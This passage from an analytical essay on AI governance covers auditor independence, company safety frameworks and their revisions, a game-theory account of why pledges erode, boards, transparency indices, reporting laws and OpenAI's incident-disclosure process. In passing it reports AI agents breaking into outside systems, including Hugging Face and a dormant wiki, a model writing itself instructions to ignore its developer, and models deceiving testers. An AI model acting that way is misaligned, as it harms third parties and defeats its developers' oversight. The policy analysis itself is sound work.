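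A pooled fund would also do little to make METR more independent, because METR depends on the companies mainly for access. That dependence would remain until companies were required to admit evaluators they did not choose.

Assigning auditors, as in Gujarat, would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. But AI evaluators are less interchangeable than pollution auditors. A specialist in biological weapons may be little help in examining an agent's permissions, and few organizations can do either job well. A fund could match evaluators to risks and then choose at random among those qualified, but the choice would be fairly predictable if there were only two candidates. Companies would also need a right to object to an evaluator on security grounds, preferably by giving their reasons to the fund, since an unexplained veto would restore much of their control over the choice.

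Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating assessors who work with a single company, so that they don't grow too close to the company. Each change would take time, because a new team has to learn how the company's systems work, and it would let more people learn the company's secrets. A compromise would be to rotate an assessment's leaders and keep some of the team, as American financial auditors do with lead partners.

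Back-checks would address bias from any source, because they test the result. Another team could rerun some of an evaluator's tests, examine a fresh sample of logs or confirm that a monitor was running. How well this deters auditors from softening findings depends on the penalty. If a back-checker examines 10% of audits and catches a softened finding half the time, the auditor has a 5% chance of being caught. To deter the auditor, the penalty then has to be at least 20 times the gain from softening the finding. If the gain is a $1 million contract, the penalty has to be at least $20 million, which a small evaluator could never pay. Losing the right to do future audits is a more realistic punishment.

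Back-checks work for facts that two teams can check in the same way, but they work poorly for a conclusion such as "catastrophic risk is low". Competent evaluators may honestly disagree about such a conclusion, so a difference does not show that either one gave in to pressure. A back-check could still test whether the evaluator reported the relevant evidence. The second team would need nearly the same access as the first, so the company would have to admit more outsiders to its most sensitive systems and pay for part of the work twice.

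## What company safety policies and ethics boards bind companies to do

Auditors often have to judge AI companies against the companies' own rules, which are mainly in the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have published since September 2023. Some companies also have a board or committee whose job includes holding management to its commitments.

### How a safety framework works

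Most frameworks consist largely of if-then promises. Anthropic (2026) describes its own that way: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. For biological weapons, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The company sets a capability threshold, such as a model being able to give someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a weapon.
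2. Staff test new models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
3. If a model has reached it, the company must have the required safeguards in place. Anthropic called its set AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It included filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model.
4. Senior people read the results and decide whether the model can go ahead.
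5. Someone may waive the requirement, either by accepting the risk that remains or by changing the rule.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models in May 2025. It has since found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous too, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic says it applies the safeguards when in doubt, which is cautious but still requires someone to decide each time.

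The power to waive or rewrite a requirement matters even more. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and would itself judge what was acceptable.

Anthropic has also changed requirements that it found hard to meet. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. It had a reasonable argument for the extension, since rushing makes tests worse. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published both changes, but a rule is not very binding if the company can amend it in the month it takes effect.

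### Who decides and who can change the rule

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' frameworks and quoted the passages on who has authority. The table compares three of the companies on the texts they had in late 2025:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who advises | Staff and outside experts, but no standing committee | Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
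| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, which can accept residual risk and can act without the advisory group | Not named |
| Who can overrule them | No committee with that specific job | The board of directors | Not stated |
| Who changes the framework | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Unnamed corporate bodies review changes |
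| What happens if rivals are less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must say so publicly | Google DeepMind may take into account how much risk it adds compared with its competitors |

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the clearest process for overruling management. Google DeepMind's process is less clear than it was under its previous framework, which named three councils. None of the three gives a regulator or an outside evaluator a say in the decision.

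Companies can also weaken a framework by making it vaguer. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate in 2020–2024. The next version dropped the figure and the dates, leaving only "historical rates". Outsiders could try to check whether research had doubled in speed, but they would struggle to prove that it had accelerated "substantially". xAI's framework of February 2025 described what the company "would" do, while the August version mostly used "may". xAI also dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues caution that the two companies' internal practices may not have changed, but outsiders can't tell whether a revision is an improvement or a retreat unless the companies publish their reasons.

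### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than most AI companies. It presented its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, which meant pausing if they weren't ready. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the promise to pause regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry.

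Anthropic says it had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous, and "we may have passed the threshold" is a weak argument for costly measures. It also says that government action has been slow and that American policy has shifted toward competitiveness. It doubts that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organization RAND. The report found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

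GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes two further arguments. The first is that if Anthropic paused while others didn't, less careful companies would lead the field and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

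Critics reply that Anthropic went back on its word. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include its promise not to proceed when proceeding would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic recalls Anthropic employees explicitly calling the policy a commitment and inviting him to hold the company to it.

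Karnofsky is right about the text, but the critics have the better argument about what people could reasonably expect. If employees describe a policy as a firm commitment, the company is responsible for that impression even if the policy contains an escape clause. The argument about incentives is stronger. A company that no longer has to pause can be more honest about its models' capabilities, although that honesty then has fewer consequences.

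The timing is compatible with either view. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic says it wanted to change the policy before reaching the highest levels, instead of making a promise it expected to break. Changing it openly is better than breaking the promise in secret, but it means Anthropic dropped the promise before it could have constrained the company very much.

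In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Every company has that freedom, and OpenAI used it when it shelved a model in September 2026.

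### Why promises weaken under competition

Game theorists would recognize Anthropic's worry about its rivals as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that companies A and B have each promised to hold back dangerous models until they have adequate safeguards. Each can keep the promise or drop it. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second:

| | B keeps its promise | B drops its promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
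| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops its promise** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If B drops its promise, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping its promise whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both drop their promises and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. This can happen even if both companies sincerely want to be careful.

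A law can change the result if someone can detect violations. Suppose a company that drops its promise has a probability *q* of getting caught and then pays a fine *F*, measured in the same units as the payoffs. If the other company keeps its promise, dropping yields 4 − *qF* on average and keeping yields 3. If the other company drops its promise, dropping yields 1 − *qF* on average and keeping yields 0. Keeping is better in both cases if *qF* is greater than 1. A fine of 2 therefore works only if the authorities catch more than half of violations, while a fine of 10 works if they catch more than one in ten. If either *q* or *F* is zero, the law doesn't change the result in this table.

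The fines companies face for breaking their own safety frameworks are so far small relative to the money they raise. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in 2026.

Companies could also make their promises conditional on each other. Suppose A and B choose again every quarter for a year, and each drops its promise once it sees that the other has done so. If both keep their promises all year, each gets 3 × 4 = 12. If A drops its promise in the first quarter and B responds in the second, A gets only 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. But if B takes three quarters to notice, A gets 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13, which is more than it would get by keeping its promise. Conditional pledges can therefore work without a law, but they need quick verification. They are much weaker if a company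 thinks one quarter's lead would decide the race, or if it knows which quarter is the last, because nobody can retaliate after that.

The clauses about rivals in existing frameworks are a crude form of conditional pledge. They might discourage a rival from lowering its safeguards if it expects others to follow and wants to avoid that. But they also permit every company to follow, and when one company lowers its standard, it lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves. The Frontier Model Forum defends some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds would disadvantage careful companies. The payoff table supports that defense for a company acting alone, but it also shows why the result is bad for everyone.

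The payoffs in the table are invented, and real ones might be less bleak. A company whose model caused a disaster could lose lawsuits as well as customers and staff. If dropping the promise raised its expected losses from such a disaster by more than 1, it would do better to keep the promise even without a fine. When Anthropic published its first framework, it hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be safer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks. But a company gives up little by publishing a framework compared with delaying an important model while a rival releases one.

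### What boards can do

A board could hold a company to a promise that competition makes expensive, provided the board has the power to do so. The five bodies below had very different powers:

| Body | Advise | See internal information | Block a release | Dismiss executives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's external AI council, 2019 | Yes | What Google chose to share | No | No |
| Axon's AI ethics board, until 2022 | Yes | Products that Axon brought to it | No | No |
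| OpenAI's nonprofit board, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Yes; it can require reports | Yes | Only through the full board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Risk reports and regular briefings | No | Only through the directors it elects |

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, with eight members and plans for four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, then president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met. This shows how easily a company can get rid of an advisory body, but it is poor evidence about whether advice works, because the dispute was about who should sit on the council.

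The ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, advised the company in 2019 against adding facial recognition to the cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to put such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board had no veto, but its members could embarrass the company by resigning, which works only once and only if the public is paying attention.

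OpenAI's board had every power listed in the table. It was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On November 17, 2023, the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered him a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

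A law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. The directors had also given employees very little explanation. Still, the case shows that a board's legal power may be of little use if the staff and the main investor can take the business elsewhere. A board that wants to stop a release for safety reasons would probably need evidence it can share, and some support inside the company, before it acts.

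OpenAI's present Safety and Security Committee has a more specific job. In September 2024, OpenAI made it independent of management, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and said that it could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Under OpenAI's framework, the board may also reverse management's decisions. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. The public record could look the same whether the committee approves everything it sees or management withdraws risky releases before a vote because it expects a refusal.

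Anthropic gave its trust the right to elect a majority of the company's board within four years. The trust began with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but only with a large supermajority, so the trustees have some protection against management but not against nearly all of the investors acting together.

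The trust has had less influence over individual decisions. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's board had to consult it about changes to the framework, so the trustees could object to the removal of the pause promise but not prevent it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and required its approval of the reviewers Anthropic selects. This partly addresses the problem of companies choosing their own auditors, although the trustees can consider only the candidates Anthropic proposes.

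### How well companies kept earlier promises

Researchers have scored two large sets of company promises. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments with the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. All but Apple signed in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done.

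The other promises date from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Companies there agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep it below them, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks that followed:

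| | White House commitments | Frameworks published after Seoul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Evidence | Companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 | The text of the frameworks |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments | 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
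| Middle of the range | Mean of 53% | Median of 18% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

The two sets of scores are not comparable because the White House study gave credit for minimal visible effort, while the framework study compared new policies with the practices of industries that have managed danger for decades. Neither study had access to what companies did in private.

Some of the White House scores are also generous. The highest average score, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies scored well mainly because they didn't make models that produce either. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the NIST consortium, but it is unclear whether members share information about risks there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

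Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. Some of these companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe, and others make few models worth stealing. The commitments were vague enough that the two researchers who independently scored each item agreed only 76% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that the central flaw was in the commitments' design, which did not require companies to report what they had done. Even a company with a high score may have done only what it would have done without signing.

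Many companies didn't fully meet the Seoul commitments either. Sixteen signed at first and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original signatories had not met every part of the commitment. By December 2025, twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that did not fully match their promises.

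The existing frameworks are strongest on procedure. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on having a protocol for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. They are weaker on the criteria for that decision. No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and nine scored zero on looking for risks not yet identified. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

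The missing risk limits make the Seoul promise hard to break. A company that sets its own threshold for "intolerable" risk and describes it in words such as "severe" can almost always argue that it has stayed below that threshold. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments and has since removed its own promise to pause. Whether the removal conflicts with the commitments depends on thresholds that Anthropic itself defines.

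### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The document is one page long. In it, each company agrees to four layers of control:

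- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, particularly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

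The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei called it only "a start".

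The accord includes measures that most of the signatories hadn't promised before. In the framework study, OpenAI was the only one of the six to score above 25% for having a board committee that oversees AI risk. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero for internal audits. If all six companies now set up a competent internal team and a board committee with real authority, their oversight will be considerably better than their frameworks described in 2025.

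But the four steps include no capability threshold, deadline, penalty or provision for stopping a release. A company could follow all of them and still release a model that its auditor considers dangerous, as long as the board committee was satisfied. The outside auditor reports to the board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. In terms of the payoff table, the accord may make a company's own directors more likely to detect a violation, but it doesn't add a fine, and rivals can't respond to a violation unless they learn of it.

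OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its agreements with four evaluators in November, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But it might have made the agreements anyway, since Altman's promise came before the accord.

### The case for voluntary rules

Companies can adopt voluntary rules before a law exists. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, two years before California adopted SB 53. A company can also revise its rules within weeks when the technology changes, which legislatures can rarely do. This flexibility allows it to replace bad rules as well as abandon good ones.

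Companies also know things that legislators would have to guess, such as which safeguards are practical. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against biological weapons, and that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but other companies have since adopted similar filters, which suggests that the safeguards were at least affordable. A law written in 2023 might have required safeguards that were less useful or impossible to build.

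Later laws can build on what companies have tried. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all call for developers to have a framework, which would have been a much stranger demand if none had existed. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the current median. A legislature could require all of those practices, each of which at least one company has already promised to follow.

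Turning voluntary promises into law may lead companies to promise less. If a company can be fined only for breaking its own framework, committing to a precise limit creates a legal risk that less careful rivals avoid by keeping their frameworks vague. Legislators can reduce this problem by specifying what every framework must contain, as the EU's code does to some extent. Companies would still write the details, but they could not escape the duty by leaving them out.

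## What public reporting reveals and what it leaves out

Rivals, customers and lawmakers can respond to a broken promise only if they find out about it. For this they mostly depend on documents that AI companies write about themselves. The best known is the system card, a report that a developer issues with a new model, covering what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and what safeguards surround it. It is one of five main channels:

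| Channel | Who chooses the content | Who checks it first | When it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System card | The developer | Usually only its own staff, though outside testers may contribute results | With the model, or some time later |
| Risk report | The developer | Outside reviewers, for some sections | Every three to six months at Anthropic |
| Safety framework | The developer | Its executives or board | Whenever the company adopts or changes it |
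| Incident report | The developer, unless a victim, researcher or journalist publishes first | Usually only its own staff; outside investigators in a few serious cases | Days to many months after the event |
| Whistleblower's account | The employee | Journalists, lawyers or officials | Unpredictably, and often after the employee has left |

A whistleblower can reveal what a company has decided to keep private. But the whistleblower may know only one team's work, have a grievance, or be unable to share the records that would prove the claim.

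Until recently, companies also decided whether to write a system card. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies' openness three times. Each time they defined 100 items that a company could disclose, collected what it had disclosed about its main model, gave a point for each item that was adequately covered, and let the company respond. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report the latest results:

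| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Public documents | Reports that companies wrote for the index | Company reports for seven; the researchers compiled the other six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is evidence that a public score can make companies more open. Every company assessed in both years published new information, and across all companies, the average was 16.6 newly disclosed items.

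The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers rewrote the items and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains, made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added companies, such as xAI, that scored very low. The new companies can't fully explain the fall, because OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The 17-point drop is probably not a precise measure, but these figures show no sign that openness grew along with the number of safety institutions.

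Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Without usage figures, outsiders can't turn a failure rate into a number of failures. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If the training data included the test questions, a good score may reflect memorization.

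A high score on this index doesn't mean a company is safe. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group averaging 36. A company can earn one point for disclosing the water used in training and one for naming the outsiders who tested the model before release, although the second disclosure is far more useful for judging danger.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models, tries to grade safety itself. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight each piece of evidence deserved, and the institute averaged their grades. Four of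 the six areas are shown here:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |
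| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" refers to plans for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's. Every company did at least as well on information sharing as it did overall.

A panel that works from documents is well suited to assessing what companies have put in writing. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and anyone can check this by comparing the old and new texts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

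The panel is much less able to judge practice. A secretive company may get an F despite good security, and careful writing may earn a company with careless engineers a fairly good score. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a model works in use. OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment, based on evidence gathered up to June 3. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Nothing OpenAI had published would have led the panel to expect a failure of that kind. A C+ is hardly an endorsement, though, and the break-in doesn't prove that the panel ranked the companies wrongly.

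The panel's judgment is also hard to check. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all seven experts agreed or that some gave a B and others a D.

### What disclosure needs in order to change conduct

Disclosure generally changes a company's conduct when the information is accurate, someone can interpret it, and that person can do something that matters to the company. For example, a hygiene grade in a restaurant window can improve the kitchen because an inspector has been inside, diners know what a C means, and they can eat elsewhere.

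AI companies' reports often fail on more than one of these. They are hard enough to interpret that CSIS, a Washington think tank, has published a guide for non-specialists, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. It warns that short benchmarks may miss behavior that appears only over long tasks or repeated exchanges, a limitation that a hospital administrator choosing software is unlikely to know about.

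Acting on the information can be even harder. A customer who dislikes a chatbot's privacy terms can switch to another chatbot, but switching doesn't help someone who fears that a model will help criminals attack the local hospital, because the criminals can still use it. For risks that fall on bystanders, the readers who matter are regulators, courts, insurers and very large customers.

### Following one claim to its evidence

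In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the coding model for which METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes. OpenAI stated in the system card that the model did not reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. How much of the evidence for that conclusion can the public see?

OpenAI's published safety framework defines the "High" level as roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

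The evidence is only partly public. One of the tests in the card used 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model solved few of them, which supports the claim. Readers can see a description of the test and the score, but not the problems, the model's attempts or the details of the grading, so they can't tell whether a better setup would have let the model solve more. OpenAI has good reasons to keep the problems private, since publishing them could reveal its research and let future models train on the answers.

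The card also doesn't state how many problems a model would have to solve before OpenAI considered it as useful as that engineer. The most direct evidence of the model's usefulness would be how much faster OpenAI's own researchers worked with it, and outsiders would have to ask OpenAI for that information.

The claim was probably true. METR's estimate is consistent with it, because a model that fails half the time on tasks of under three hours is a poor substitute for an engineer. But without METR's separate test, readers would have had only the card and would have had to take much more on trust. Even a reader who had found a serious mistake could only have complained publicly, since nobody outside OpenAI had the job of approving the release.

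Other companies' cards have similar gaps. Wan and colleagues found that developers usually report a wide range of tests but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

### What the law makes companies report

Two sets of rules now limit what companies can leave unreported. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

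| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, and publish and justify any major change within 30 days | Send it to the EU's AI Office |
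| New model | Publish a report by release, with a summary of catastrophic risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | Send a detailed report to the AI Office, normally by release |
| Serious incident | Tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Tell the AI Office within 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm |
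| What the public receives | The framework and model reports, with redactions; from 2027, an anonymized yearly summary of incidents | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, risks that a system card may barely cover. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to read the card carefully.

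Companies now write documents specifically for these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has sections on model reports and on telling authorities about incidents. OpenAI (2026) describes its older safety framework as the foundation of its approach and says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

The biggest gap is in what counts as an incident, because both SB 53 and the EU's code may leave out some near-misses. Most of SB 53's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody may or may not qualify. The EU's code has a similar problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms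 the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the takeover of a dormant German wiki by OpenAI's agents did not fit cleanly as either a security breach or serious harm.

The public also learns less than the authorities do. California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law. This can be sensible, because officials may be better placed to act than the public, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether officials did anything.

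### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can fill some of these gaps if they can speak without severe penalties. Under OpenAI's former exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024 after the news site Vox exposed them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

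SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update anyone who uses it on the investigation. Signatories to the EU's code are expected not to punish workers who tell the authorities about well-founded concerns over systemic risk.

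California's whistleblower protection is narrow in two ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes a salesperson or contractor who discovers a problem. It also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, not reports to outside evaluators or journalists. An employee in the position of the two men who believe OpenAI fired them over their contacts with evaluators would therefore need other legal protection.

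### OpenAI's incident framework

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI set up a voluntary process for reporting incidents that fall below the legal thresholds. The company distinguishes these incidents from a model's general properties, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. A system card might report that a model deceives testers in 1% of trials, while an incident report would describe what a model did on a particular day.

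Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports no fixed timetable for them. If the teams decide against disclosing a case, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leadership.

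ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had often waited to disclose incidents until it could combine several in one report or add them to a system card. The six reports it released with the framework included a case from October 2025, about 11 months earlier. Under the new targets, a similar case might become public in under three weeks.

The deadlines are weakest for the most serious incidents. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Taking longer is reasonable when a victim needs time to repair its systems, and OpenAI may publish an initial notice in the meantime. But OpenAI could have set a final date for these cases too, or let someone outside the company approve extensions.

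Reporting quickly also has a drawback. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* points out that the company has the evidence first and is under financial and political pressure to offer a coherent story. Anthropic claimed early on that its models had believed they were in a simulation, then later withdrew the claim. That is a good reason to publish observations quickly and explanations more slowly.

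Incident reports also give counts without the totals needed to calculate rates. In one of the six cases, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had written itself instructions such as to ignore its developer's messages. That would be 1% of the summaries if the model had written 2,700, but one in a million if it had written 27 million. OpenAI warned that the reports don't show how common such behavior is and aren't a full account of known cases, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. California's attorney general later put the number of known incidents at 80, Reuters reported. He may have used a different definition, and without a shared one nobody can compare his count with OpenAI's or tell whether things are improving. OpenAI plans to work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria, and on ways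 to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Secrecy that protects and secrecy that hides

Some details should stay private. Quoting the exact wording that gets past a filter for biological weapons would help anyone trying to build such a weapon. Describing an unrepaired flaw in a victim's network would make a second attack more likely. Published test questions soon end up in training data, which makes the test results unreliable.

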